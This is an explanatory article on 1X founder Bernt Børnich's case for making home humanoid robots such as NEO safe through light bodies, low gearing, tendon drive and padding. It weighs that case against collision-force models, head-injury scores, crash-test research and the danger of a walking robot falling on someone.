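# Bernt Børnich's case for making home humanoid robots safe through hardware

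## Børnich's argument that home robots need safe hardware

Dozens of companies build humanoid robots, which are machines shaped roughly like people. Most aim first at factories and warehouses, where barriers and trained staff keep accidents down. Bernt Børnich, a Norwegian engineer, wants to put them in people's homes. He is the founder and chief executive of 1X, which makes a 30 kg walking robot called NEO. He argues that a robot can live among people only if its body is harmless in a collision, whatever its software does. He therefore relies first on motors, cables and padding for safety, and only then on artificial intelligence.

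Børnich has a bachelor's degree in robotics and nano-electronics from the University of Oslo. According to RAISE Summit's speaker biography, *Bernt Børnich*, he first wrote backend software for businesses and then moved to embedded systems, the small computers inside devices, some of them medical. Sources differ on when he started his company, originally called Halodi Robotics. Segal (2025), in *1X*, a profile for an investment firm's research arm, gives May 2014 and lists Phuong Nguyen, Jørgen Sundell and Pål Løken as co-founders. Slush's speaker biography, *BERNT ØIVIND BØRNICH*, also gives 2014. Ansys' *Engineering a ‘Soft Collision’ Between Humans and Humanoid Robots* (2022), an interview with Børnich on the engineering software company's blog, gives 2015 and names Stein Erik Maurice as his co-founder. Halodi's first robot, Eve, had arms and a head but rolled on wheels. The company showed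 it in public in July 2017 and later found customers for it in security and logistics. In March 2023, according to Segal, Halodi renamed itself 1X and turned from commercial pilots to the home, and in August 2024 it unveiled NEO Beta, a prototype with legs.

### Energy, gears and two kinds of safety

Children's scissors have blunt tips, so a careless child can do little damage with them. Engineers call this intrinsic safety. It comes from a machine's physical properties (its mass, stiffness and stored energy), so it holds even when the software fails. Some table saws instead use control-based safety, in which sensors and software detect a danger and slow, stop or redirect the machine. The saw's blade is as sharp as any other, but when a sensor detects a finger, a brake stops the blade within milliseconds. This works very well unless the sensor or the brake fails.

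Børnich talks constantly about energy, by which he mostly means kinetic energy, the energy an object has because it is moving. It equals half the mass times the square of the speed. A robot arm with 5 kg of moving mass carries 2.5 joules at one metre per second, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 25 centimetres. At two metres per second it carries 10 joules, about as much as the same bag after a one-metre fall. When the arm hits a person, that energy goes into bending the robot, squashing its padding or injuring the person.

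A small electric motor usually spins fast but pushes weakly, so builders put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. A hand winch works the same way, using many easy turns of the handle to lift a heavy load a short distance. The gear ratio is the number of turns the motor makes for one turn of the joint. At a ratio of 100:1, the rotor, which is the spinning part of the motor, turns ten times as fast as it would at 10:1 for the same movement of the arm. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same rotor stores a hundred times as much energy even though the arm moves no faster.

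The gear ratio also affects how a joint responds when a person pushes on it. A parked car rolls easily in neutral but barely moves in first gear, because the wheels have to turn the engine over. A joint is backdrivable if an outside push can turn its motor. In *NEO's Hands* (2026), 1X says that robot hands commonly use ratios of 100:1 and 200:1, high enough for friction to absorb a touch before it reaches the motor. 1X gives its own ratios as roughly 5:1 to 15:1, which lets a finger yield when pushed.

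1X published an essay by Børnich called *A Gearless Future*. In a passage quoted on the forum Robots Around the House, he wrote that a humanoid with 80:1 gears might move its foot as though a 24 kg weight were strapped to it, compared with half a kilogram for the 1X system. The rotor adds this resistance at the joint, an effect engineers call reflected inertia. Both figures come from 1X.

### The argument, step by step

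Børnich makes his case in pieces, across a decade of interviews. Set in order, with the missing steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. A robot that does chores in a home will touch people and things, sometimes by accident. (Børnich states this.)
2. The harm a contact does depends on its energy and its force. (He states the part about energy; the part about force is supplied.)
3. Software can fail, or can react too late to prevent the contact. (Supplied. The argument needs it.)
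4. A robot can be strong without carrying much energy when it moves. (He states this.)
5. Therefore designers must limit the energy in the body itself. (His conclusion.)

Børnich makes most of this argument in the Ansys interview, where he says he and his colleagues began by asking why robot helpers did not exist when everyone seemed to want them. They decided that such a robot had to be safe, capable and affordable, and that earlier products had managed two of the three at best. Robots that wave and talk are fairly safe and fairly cheap, but they can't do physical work. Industrial robots can, and their prices are falling, but they are dangerous. He gives the example of an industrial arm, which moves fast, almost stops to pick something up, then moves again. It has to slow down, he says, because at full speed it has so much energy that any touch would break either the robot or the object.

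People routinely make contact with objects. Børnich says of picking up his coffee, "I collide with the cup." His point about contact therefore applies to ordinary tasks as well as accidents. Grasping, wiping and carrying all involve touching things, so a robot that treated every touch as a fault could not do housework.

His other example is bumping into a colleague in an office hallway, which "might be awkward, but it's not dangerous". A 70 kg adult walking at 1.4 metres per second carries nearly 70 joules, as much as the bag of sugar after a fall of seven metres. The bump is still harmless because shoulders give, both people sway, and only part of each body's mass is involved in the collision. The example therefore shows the value of softness at least as much as the value of low energy. Børnich's design allows for this, since he describes Eve as soft and compliant, with everything giving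 way, but his shorthand about energy leaves it out. The energy argument works better for a reaching arm, which in a person is light and slow.

Another reason to treat force separately from kinetic energy is that a slowly closing bench vice has almost no kinetic energy but can still crush a finger.

Few people dispute that software can fail, but Børnich does not argue the point in the Ansys interview, and the evidence comes mostly from others. Metz's *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*, a 2025 New York Times report, describes NEO struggling with the refrigerator door in Børnich's own house because its Wi-Fi connection had dropped. A technician in the basement had to restart it. Børnich himself gave success rates that autumn for NEO working without a remote operator, which Hard Fork's *We Met NEO, the Viral Humanoid Robot + HatGPT* (2025) reports as over 90% for opening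 doors and around 80% for fetching objects. Failing to fetch an object is different from hitting a person, and the software has improved since. Still, The New Yorker's *ROBOT REVOLUTION* (2026) said of NEO the following summer that "no one really knows what it can or cannot do."

Even software that makes no mistakes needs time to react. If an arm moves at one metre per second and the system takes a tenth of a second to detect a child and begin braking, the arm travels ten centimetres before it starts to slow.

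Daniele Pucci, who runs the competing humanoid maker Generative Bionics, also worries about fallible software. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), he distinguishes a machine that is "clever on average" from one that is "safe in the worst case". But the interview also discusses touch sensors over the robot's whole body, which are a control-based measure. Someone can accept that software is fallible and respond with more sensing, so that premise alone does not establish Børnich's conclusion that home robots need safe hardware.

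Børnich's argument also depends on his claim that a safe robot can be strong. Making a robot weak is an easy way to make it harmless, as with robots that only wave and talk. But Børnich says Eve can exert a lot of force while moving with minimal energy, because "those two things aren't necessarily related." He is right about the physics. A person leaning on a heavy door pushes hard and hardly moves, and a motor holding a load in place has no kinetic energy. Eve's work as a security guard included opening heavy doors.

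The motor is difficult to build because, without high gearing, it must produce a large turning force (torque) at low speed while staying light. Børnich calls this a very hard problem. He told Ansys that he still did most of the motor design himself and that, by his own figures, Eve had about three times the power-to-weight ratio of anything its size on the open market. In Koetsier's *Neo humanoid robot*, 1X design chief Dar Sleeper says NEO's moving limbs carry so little energy that its joints need no springs or dampers, which also saves parts.

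Børnich described safe interaction outside the factory as a hardware problem in an interview with Jeff Frick for the YouTube channel of the Humanoids Summit, an industry conference. *Tendons, Not Gears*, an undated post by Frick, quotes him as saying, "This is not an AI problem. This is a hardware problem ..." His examples were a robot stepping on the ground and a robot accidentally touching someone.

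That conclusion does not establish the stronger claim that the body is harmless whatever the software does. Kinetic energy depends on speed as well as mass, and in normal use the software sets the speed. A light arm with low gearing carries less energy than a heavy one at the same speed, but it may still cause harm at the highest speed its motors can reach. To support the stronger claim, 1X would have to show that a blow at that speed is tolerable, and the Ansys interview contains no figure that shows this.

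### What has changed since the early years

In its early years, Segal writes, Halodi rejected the high-ratio gears that were standard in robotics and built a cable-driven transmission around its own motor, Revo1. Nash (2019), in *Halodi Robotics’ EVEr3*, interviewed Børnich for the Robohub podcast, and the two discussed how low gear ratios made Eve safe around people. In July 2026 the company, by then called 1X, was still making the same case about NEO's fingers, writing that a machine that perceives by touching "had better be gentle by construction". The three requirements, "safe, capable, and affordable", also still appear in Børnich's RAISE Summit biography for a 2026 event.

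His account of where the robots should go has changed much more. In 2022, when the company had just signed a deal for 140 robots with a security firm, he named security, retail, logistics and healthcare as the first markets and care at home as the long-term hope. By the launch of NEO Beta, homes came first. "Our priority is safety," he said in 1X's *Meet NEO Beta, a humanoid robot for the home* (2024), because safety allowed the company to put the robot into homes and gather feedback there. Humanoid.guide's *1x CEO talks about putting humanoid in homes* summarises his conversation with The Robot Report Podcast soon afterwards, in which he linked the home to the need for varied training data. In August 2025, he explained in Moonshots' *Humanoid Robots Are Coming to Your Home This Decade* (2025) that Eve robots doing logistics and guard work had stopped improving after 20 to 40 hours of learning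 because factory work is more repetitive than work in homes.

Børnich (2025) leads with chores when addressing a general audience. In his TED talk, *Meet NEO, Your Robot Butler in Training*, he had the robot vacuum and water plants on stage.

By July 2026 Børnich had a second purpose for the humanlike body. In All-In's *The $1/Hour Worker* (2026), he said that a robot close enough to a human can learn from ordinary video of people, which is immensely plentiful on the internet. The likeness has to extend to small physical details, including the friction of the skin and the "impact energy when touching the table". He called this a decade-long bet. In the 2022 interview, he had instead said that matching Eve's joints to a person's let a remote operator control the robot easily. He also told All-In that NEO was for all of society, "Not just in homes."

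The turn towards learning makes safe hardware more important. 1X wants the robot in homes so that its software can become reliable, which means people will live with it while it still makes mistakes. A company that waited for reliable software before entering homes could rely on control-based safety. In Bridges' *1X at 10*, Børnich called safety and affordability without a loss of performance "the only way" to have robots "live and learn among us".

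### How much he claims for hardware

Børnich does not hold that a soft, light body is enough. On NVIDIA's AI Podcast in 2025, he said that robots can learn to be careful around a pet, or to hold a door open for an elderly person, only by living among people.

Unlike holding the door, which is a matter of manners, being careful around a pet is partly a matter of physical safety, and Børnich says robots have to learn it. His claim that "This is not an AI problem" is therefore best read narrowly, as being about what happens when the robot's own body touches someone. He wants the hardware to protect people from harm in such contact while the robot is still learning to be careful. How well it can do so depends on how much a light body, low gearing and padding soften a blow.

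## How a light body, tendon drive and padding change a collision

Børnich uses low gearing to reduce reflected inertia, the resistance that a motor's rotor adds at the joint. Reflected inertia equals the rotor's own inertia times the square of the gear ratio. In Robohub's *Designing our home service robot from the ground up* (2016), an article about Eve, Børnich and his co-founder Phuong Nguyen gave the example of a 100:1 ratio. This multiplies the rotor's inertia by 10,000, so even a very light rotor makes the arm hard to push. Gear friction also grows with the ratio, but not with its square.

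At the 5:1 to 15:1 that 1X gives for NEO's fingers, the multiplier is only 25 to 225. The reduction in reflected inertia is smaller than the change in the multiplier, because a motor with lower gearing has to produce more torque and therefore needs a bigger rotor. In *Factors influencing actuator's backdrivability in human-centered robotics*, Lopez Garcia, Saerens and colleagues compared motors from one manufacturer's catalogue and found that rotor inertia rises roughly with torque to the power of 1.5. If a designer goes from 100:1 to 10:1 and wants the same strength at the joint, the motor needs ten times the torque, and on that trend its rotor has about 32 times the inertia. The reflected inertia then falls by a factor of about three instead of a hundred. Lopez Garcia and colleagues dispute the common view among roboticists that low ratios are the best way to make light, backdrivable joints.

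1X's answer is to build motors that produce more torque for their weight. In 2016 Børnich and Nguyen claimed their motors produced almost four times as much torque per kilogram as any motor on the market. When 1X opened orders for NEO, the company claimed its motors had the highest torque density on Earth, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*.

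*A Gearless Future*, which 1X presents as Børnich's vision for its robots, describes a drop in inertia at the foot from 24 kg to half a kilogram, a 48-fold reduction. The passage quoted on Robots Around the House doesn't show the calculation. Lowering the gear ratio from 80:1 to about 11.5:1 would achieve that reduction if the rotor stayed the same. But if the rotors followed the catalogue trend, even removing the gears altogether would cut the inertia only about ninefold. The half-kilogram figure is therefore plausible only if 1X's motors are far better than ordinary ones, or if the conventional robot in the comparison had an unusually heavy rotor.

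### Cables, padding and covered joints

Strong, low-geared motors are heavy, and a heavy motor at the wrist would make the hand dangerous again. Tendon drive avoids this by letting the motors sit closer to the body. In Eve's arm, pairs of tight cables wrapped around drums and pulled against each other, which removed the slack. Børnich and Nguyen wrote that they shaped the drums to keep friction close to zero. Cables also linked the motors in pairs, so two could share the work of one movement and make the robot up to twice as strong. Børnich and Nguyen said that the arm weighed 3 kg from the shoulder down and could carry 10 kg, and that a person could move Eve with the touch of a finger.

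Their article never discusses injury. They wanted backdrivable joints so that software could control the robot's forces precisely and the robot could save energy and survive knocks. Børnich argues that the same hardware also makes a robot safer.

The motors that move NEO's fingers sit in the forearm and pull tendons that run through the wrist. 1X has filmed the fingers giving way when someone slaps them, hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. The films are good evidence that the fingers yield, but they don't measure the force on a person the hand hits.

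1X covers the robot's mechanism with a lattice of soft polymer and a knitted nylon suit, according to its product page, *NEO*. Padding spreads a blow over a longer distance and time, which lowers the peak force but doesn't remove the energy. Joint covers keep fingers out of the gaps that close when a limb bends, and 1X calls the surface "entirely pinch proof". The covers can't protect someone caught between the robot and a wall.

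NEO is also light for its size. Oitzman (2024), in *1X unveils NEO Beta as it prepares to deploy humanoids*, reported a target weight of 25 kg, although the Beta prototype was somewhat heavier. He listed Unitree's G1 at 35 kg, Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 at 57 kg and Figure 02 at 70 kg. NEO now weighs 30 kg, a fifth more than the target but less than half as much as Figure 02.

A robot's total weight matters a great deal if the robot falls on someone. It matters less when the robot's hand hits someone, because the person feels only the effective mass, which is the mass that bears on the point of contact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, crashed robot arms into dummy heads at the German Aerospace Center and a car-testing facility. Their lightweight arm weighed 14 kg, but its effective mass in the head tests was about 4 kg.

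### A blow to the head in numbers

A simple model treats the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them. The peak force is then:

peak force = speed × √(reduced mass × stiffness)

The reduced mass is the product of the two masses divided by their sum, and it is always smaller than the lighter mass. Stiffness is the force needed to squash the contact by a given distance, so bone has a high stiffness and foam a low one.

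The examples below assume a 4.5 kg head that is free to move. They also assume effective masses and stiffnesses, because 1X lists neither for NEO. The higher stiffness, 100,000 newtons per metre, is about what Haddadin and colleagues use for the upper jaw. The lower stiffness is for the whole contact when there is padding between the robot and the head. The only figure from 1X is the speed of 8 metres per second, which it lists for NEO's hands.

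| Case | Robot's effective mass | Stiffness | Speed | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light hand, no padding | 1 kg | 100,000 N/m | 1 m/s | about 290 N |
| Light hand, padding | 1 kg | 10,000 N/m | 1 m/s | about 90 N |
| Heavy arm, no padding | 10 kg | 100,000 N/m | 1 m/s | about 560 N |
| Light hand, thick padding | 1 kg | 10,000 N/m | 8 m/s | about 720 N |

In the first case the reduced mass is 1 × 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.82 kg. Multiplying it by the stiffness and taking the square root gives a force of about 290 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30 kg load. Padding cuts this force by more than two thirds.

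Ten times the effective mass only doubles the force on a head that is free to move, because the impact pushes the head away. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that an effective mass of about 17 kg already produces 90% of the force of an infinitely heavy robot at the same speed. A light limb therefore helps most when it is much lighter than the head. If a robot walked into someone's head with its full weight behind the contact, the force would be nearly the same whether the robot weighed 30 kg or 70 kg.

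The force keeps rising with speed, however. At 8 metres per second, even the padded hand reaches about 720 newtons, more than the 660 at which Haddadin and colleagues expect an upper jaw to break. Keeping the force that low would require the contact to compress by 7 centimetres, nearly all of it in the padding. 1X doesn't list the thickness of the lattice on NEO's hands, but human-sized hands have little room for 7 centimetres of padding. If the padding could compress by 2 centimetres, it would bottom out at a little over 2 metres per second, and a faster collision would be much more like an unpadded one. At 1 metre per second it would compress by only 9 millimetres, so thin padding could work well in ordinary, slow contact.

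Low gearing also makes high speeds easier to reach. For the same motor speed, a joint geared at 10:1 turns ten times as fast as one geared at 100:1. Haddadin and colleagues raise a similar problem with springy joints, which can store energy and release it to move the limb faster than its motor could. They conclude that a joint capable of higher speed is more dangerous in the worst case. Software can keep NEO's hands well below 8 metres per second, but relying on that limit is control-based safety rather than safety through hardware.

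### What a Head Injury Criterion below 250 means

1X lists one injury score for NEO, a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car engineers calculate HIC from the acceleration of a dummy's head during a crash:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

The times are in seconds and the acceleration is in g, the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers try every interval up to a fixed maximum, usually 15 or 36 milliseconds, and keep the highest result. The power of 2.5 makes a short, violent jolt count for much more than a long, gentle push. American car-safety rules have used limits of 1,000 for the 36-millisecond maximum and 700 for the 15-millisecond maximum with an average-sized adult dummy.

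1X's specification gives no test method for its score of below 250, so the score is less reassuring than it sounds. Nobody could repeat the test from the specification, because it leaves out the speed of the blow, the part of the robot that struck, the dummy and the time interval.

Even with those details, one could tell little about ordinary injuries from the score. Haddadin and colleagues also tested a 2,350 kg industrial robot, which scored 246 at 3.7 metres per second, so it too would meet 1X's figure. The light, unpadded hand in the example above would score only about 70 at 8 metres per second, even though its peak force would be about 2,300 newtons, more than three times the force that breaks an upper jaw. A blow to a harder spot, such as the forehead, would score higher.

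HIC gives such low scores because engineers designed it for car crashes, which are usually tested at about 10 metres per second or more, and mainly to distinguish life-threatening head injuries from less serious ones. It can miss a broken cheekbone, a cut or a damaged eye. It also misses slow crushing, which hardly accelerates the head. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that contact force is a better measure for most robot accidents. NEO's top hand speed is closer to that of a car crash, so a low HIC would be worth knowing if 1X measured it at that speed.

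Early robotics researchers overestimated the danger of collisions. According to Haddadin and colleagues, the two groups that first applied the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) to robots in 2004, Zinn and colleagues and Bicchi and Tonietti, entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. This made each acceleration value 9.8 times too large. Because HIC raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, the scores were about 300 times too high.

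### What the crash tests found

The same two groups also proposed making robots safer with soft joints that would separate the heavy motor from the limb, so that a person struck by the limb would not have to stop the motor as well. Børnich's low gearing has a similar aim, since it makes the motor easier to turn by pushing on the limb.

To test how much this helps, Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. The arm had conventional, highly geared joints with a little natural give. The sharpest part of a blow to the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the load reached the motor. In simulations, softer joints left the HIC unchanged at about 29, and the researchers concluded that a lighter motor would not have helped either. The severity of the blow depended on the limb's own mass, its speed and the hardness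 of its surface.

This result weakens the part of Børnich's case that rests on gear ratios, at least for hard blows to the head. Low gearing would help more in a robot with very stiff joints, or in a blow to a soft part of the body, where contact lasts longer. But the result supports putting the motors further up the limb and adding padding. Haddadin and colleagues recommend a soft covering for this kind of impact.

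Their tests also support Børnich's distrust of software in fast collisions. They tried several automatic reactions, including some triggered by a sensor that detected the impact almost instantly. None lowered the injury scores, because the motors could not remove the energy quickly enough. They also had the arm strike a volunteer on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, and on the head at up to 1.5 metres per second. The volunteer was not injured, so a suitable body can protect someone from blows like these even when the robot reacts too late.

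When the person can't move away, for example because a wall is behind them, a heavy robot becomes far more dangerous than a light one. In simulations of a trapped head, the lightweight arm pressed on the upper jaw with 600 newtons at 1 metre per second, just under the breaking force. At 2 metres per second it reached 1,200 newtons and broke the bone. The 2,350 kg robot reached 23,600 newtons. The energy stored in a fast-spinning rotor also adds to the danger, because it has time to reach the person. A light body and low gearing therefore help more when the person is trapped than when they can move away.

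A light body, tendon drive and padding don't remove the danger. A nearly straight arm can push very hard along its length while moving slowly, much as a person can with a nearly straight leg. It is also hard to push back, because a force along a straight arm barely turns its joints, however low their gearing. Haddadin and colleagues simulated their lightweight arm straightening against a trapped head. Without contact detection, the arm could push hard enough to break the upper jaw from a little more than 27 centimetres before full stretch. Software that detected the contact and stopped the arm cut this distance to about 2 centimetres, and a more sensitive setting kept the force below the breaking point throughout.

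Unlike their arm, NEO isn't bolted down, so its feet would probably slip before it pushed sideways with much more than its own weight of about 300 newtons, unless something braced it from behind. It can pull upwards harder, since 1X lists a maximum lift of 70 kg, which takes nearly 700 newtons.

The breaking forces in these studies come from tests on cadavers. Haddadin and colleagues caution that the data cannot be applied to children or elderly people, which matters for a robot in a family home.

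### Can a highly geared joint be gentle?

A gentle joint may not need low gearing. In *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*, Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) used a compact 222:1 gearbox with friction low enough for an outside push to turn the motor. Their software estimates the push from the motor's behaviour and makes the motor give way, so the joint responds as though it had half its real inertia.

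They mounted one such joint on a test rig and had it hit a device that imitates a human abdomen. They took their force limit for the abdomen, 220 newtons, from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people. From a series of slower impacts, they calculated that the motor could run at 7,000 turns per minute before the force exceeded this limit. The joint itself would then rotate at 32 turns per minute, about as fast as the base joint of a common industrial robot arm.

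This shows that a highly geared joint can still yield, and Borremans and colleagues add that low-geared motors tend to be large and heavy. But their joint relies on software for much of its gentleness, which Børnich wants to avoid. About 97% of the joint's inertia came from the motor. By their figures, with the software off, the end of the 14.5-centimetre test arm would hit someone like a mass of nearly 60 kg. The software's estimates were also less accurate in hard contacts, such as with a skull, where errors sometimes reached 20 to 40%. The 7,000-turn limit applies only to the abdomen.

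Børnich and Nguyen had criticized rival designs of this kind ten years earlier in their Robohub article. They described robots that use force sensors to imitate a backdrivable joint, robots with springs in their joints, and robots whose supposedly low gear ratios were still 100:1 or more. They wrote that all of these work well at low speeds but cannot match the speed and dexterity of a human arm. The Brussels joint doesn't settle that dispute, because the end of the test arm would move at only about half a metre per second at the joint's calculated limit.

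## The objection that a walking robot can fall on someone

A walking robot can also fall on someone, hitting them with far more of its mass than an arm would. Roboticist Rodney Brooks raised this danger in September 2025 in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay mostly about robot hands. Brooks started building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of them to factories. His current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

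Brooks writes that people walk in a springy way, with the Achilles tendon storing energy at one step and returning it at the next. Some purely mechanical walkers can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiffer and use powerful motors to keep their balance. When one starts to tip, its motors pump energy into the legs. If it recovers, the legs release that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs still have the energy and swing freely into whatever is nearby. Better balancing software makes falls rarer, but Brooks considers the remaining falls very dangerous.

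Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. That is hardly possible in a home, and a robot that cares for an elderly person has to let the person lean on it. He doubts that anyone will certify walking robots to share space with people until someone invents a much safer kind.

Brooks also warns against taking comfort from how safe it feels to stand beside a small humanoid. If a designer doubles every dimension of a robot, its mass grows eightfold, and he concludes that balancing it takes at least eight times the energy. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, rather than eight, because the larger robot's centre of mass also drops twice as far.

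NEO, however, is much lighter than a small robot scaled up to its height would be. Unitree's G1 is 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, according to *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A G1 enlarged to NEO's height in the same proportions would weigh about 75 kg, while NEO weighs 30 kg.

### How much energy a fall releases

A rough estimate treats the robot as a uniform rod that topples stiffly from upright, pivoting at its feet. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the company's figures for NEO, including a height of 1.68 metres. The middle of the rod drops by half that height:

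energy released = mass × 9.81 × half the height = 30 × 9.81 × 0.84 ≈ 250 joules

The top of the rod moves fastest:

speed of the head at the floor = √(3 × 9.81 × height) ≈ 7 metres per second

A ball dropped from the same height would land at only 5.7 metres per second.

| Case | Energy |
|---|---|
| NEO walking at 1.4 m/s | about 29 J |
| G1 toppling | about 220 J |
| NEO toppling | about 250 J |
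| NEO toppling with 25 kg held one metre up | about 490 J |
| NEO running at its listed top speed of 6.2 m/s | about 577 J |
| A 70 kg robot of NEO's height toppling | about 577 J |

NEO therefore releases more than eight times as much energy when it falls over as it carries when it walks. The one-kilogram bag of sugar would have to fall 25 metres to release as much. Running involves still more energy, though Mchunu notes that there is little independent evidence of NEO running at its listed speed. If NEO falls while holding a 25 kg load, the most that 1X lists for carrying, and doesn't let go, the energy of the fall nearly doubles.

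Other figures in the table support Børnich's case. A falling NEO releases only about a tenth more energy than the much shorter G1, and less than half as much as a 70 kg robot of NEO's height. Families already live with the risk of an adult falling on someone, and a 70 kg adult who toppled stiffly would also release more than twice as much energy as NEO, though adults rarely fall that way.

The harm depends on where the robot lands. If a child one metre tall were standing where NEO's head comes down, the head would hit the child at about 4.5 metres per second. Treating NEO as a rod pivoting at its base, the effective mass at its head is a third of its total mass, or 10 kg. The collision model used earlier for a padded hand, with the same soft contact and 4.5 kg human head, gives a peak force of nearly 800 newtons, which is above the 660 newtons at which an adult's upper jaw breaks. This calculation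 assumes that the padding can compress by 8 centimetres and that the child's head is free to move away, whereas a blow from above would press the head down onto the neck.

In the same model, a 70 kg robot would hit a head that is free to move with only about 10% more force than NEO. NEO's low weight makes a bigger difference when the person is lying on the floor or in bed, where the heavier robot would produce about 50% more force. Someone pinned under NEO would also have at most 30 kg to push off, instead of 70 kg.

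A real robot differs from a rod in ways that mostly reduce the danger. Its knees can bend, its arms can break the fall, its padding absorbs some of the energy, and it may strike the person only a glancing blow. But swinging legs, which are Brooks's main worry, would add energy that the rod model leaves out.

### Why cutting the power is no safe stop

On most machines, an emergency stop cuts the power, and the machine stays where it is. A standing humanoid must run its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. As chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, Melonee Wise complained that the industry lacked even the "easy big red button" to stop a robot, Tech Briefs reported.

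Agility had learned this with its own robot, Digit, which collapsed during a demonstration in Chicago. Co-founder Jonathan Hurst explained the collapse to Flaig in *‘It’s a major inflection point for humanity’*. Hurst said that in an ordinary fall, Digit catches itself with its arms and gets up again. In Chicago, a bug made the safety system detect a fault that didn't exist and shut down all the power electronics, so the arms had no power to catch the robot. Agility fixed the bug within a week, but Hurst said there were many more bugs.

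A second problem came from Agility's safety controller, which was outside the robot. If Digit lost its connection to the controller, it fell, as the company recounts in *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit comes to rest and then cuts the power, according to The Robot Report. Edwards (2025), in *Agility Robotics adds new capabilities to its humanoid robot*, lists both among the features Agility presented that spring. The company still kept every Digit at customers' sites behind barriers.

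A controlled stop requires a working battery, motors, sensors and at least some working software, so it is a form of control-based safety. This is the most serious difficulty for Børnich's claim that the body can be harmless whatever the software does. If its software crashes, a walking robot falls, whereas a wheeled one can stay upright, and the walking robot's low weight and padding matter only once it is falling.

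Børnich's low gearing may even make a loss of power worse. A joint with a 100:1 gear ratio still resists a push after its motor goes dead, but a backdrivable joint gives way, so an unpowered NEO would probably fold at the knees and hips under its own weight sooner than a highly geared robot of the same weight. That could be an advantage, since a folding body lands nearer its own feet than one that topples stiffly. Only tests on NEO could show which effect matters more. Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would prevent folding, but a robot that locks in the middle of a step can still tip over.

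Agility's latest answer is Digit 5, a robot unveiled in September 2026 that watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down when they come near (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, so less energy is left to release if something then fails. But this only works if the robot notices the person early enough to sit down.

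According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without barriers, which earlier models could not do. The article adds that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk around people than similar wheeled machines. It quotes Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, as saying that "the path to getting to the home is through industry", which is the reverse of 1X's plan. Stacker reports that Hurst has put household humanoids more than ten years away. This view suits Agility's business, since it sells to factories and warehouses, but the company has also seen its own robots fall.

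### Can a robot fall gently?

Humanoids fall much less than they did in 2015, when they fell "constantly", according to a writer in Quanta Magazine (2026). But Xu and colleagues write that balance software can reduce unexpected falls but not eliminate them. A group at the engineers' association IEEE that is studying standards for humanoids named physical stability as the main safety problem, MIT Technology Review reports.

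Nobody knows how often humanoids fall on people. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving people and humanoids from research papers, industry reports and online videos. The most common type was a fall onto a person, with 18 events, compared with 15 blows from an arm or torso. These numbers aren't an injury rate, because half of the events come from videos that Wen selected and the total hours of safe operation are unknown. The timing in the videos may be more useful. A small slip of the foot became a sideways lurch in about 1.2 seconds, which gives an elderly person or a small child little chance to step away.

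Several groups have taught robots to fall with less damage. Starting from five human demonstrations, Xu and colleagues trained a G1 to turn a fall onto its side, cushion it with an arm and get up again. Among the methods they compared, letting the robot go limp produced the highest accelerations and forces. *SafeFall* (2025) describes software that waits until a fall is unavoidable and then takes control to limit the damage. Both methods aim to protect the robot, and neither trains it to avoid bystanders, even though landing on a person would cushion the robot more than landing on the floor. Both also need power and working software, so they would not have helped Digit in Chicago.

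Børnich does not appear to have answered Brooks in public. In the contacts he usually describes, such as picking up a cup or bumping into a colleague, the robot stays on its feet. But his design suggests a reply, and a reader came close to making it in the comments under Brooks's essay, proposing that a falling robot should cut its motors so that its legs don't flail, and that low mass and padding would soften the fall. Brooks replied that the limbs are already moving fast by the time the robot detects the fall, and that cutting the power does not remove that energy, "like an axe falling on you". He did not address the padding, and he assumed "heavy metal machines", which does not describe NEO well.

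The best evidence on padding comes from *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of whom work for the robotics company EngineAI, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a thin material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they pushed the robot over, the covering cut the peak pressure on the floor by about 42%. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, peak pressure fell by 59%. The robot broke after one or two hard falls without the covering but survived more than thirty in a row with it, including some caused by a loss of power.

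That is a large benefit from a passive layer, and it supports Børnich's view that hardware can help when software has failed. It doesn't show that such a fall is harmless to a person, because Wang and colleagues measured pressure on a floor and a bag, without a dummy or any estimate of injury. Padding can also lower pressure by spreading the same force over a larger area. In a separate test, the researchers dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto the material, delivering about 49 joules, a fifth of what NEO would release by toppling. A layer 12 millimetres thick cut the peak force by 87%, to 11,200 newtons. The force on a person would be lower because a body would give way more than the test rig did, but padding this thin clearly cannot absorb a whole fall.

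Brooks allows that a better walking robot is possible, and NEO has some features that such a robot might need. It is light, its surface is soft, and its low-geared motors should store less energy in their rotors when a leg swings. But it doesn't walk the way Brooks admires in people. Its tendons carry force from the motors, whereas the human Achilles tendon is a spring. NEO has to balance with its motors, as other humanoids do.

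### The case for wheels

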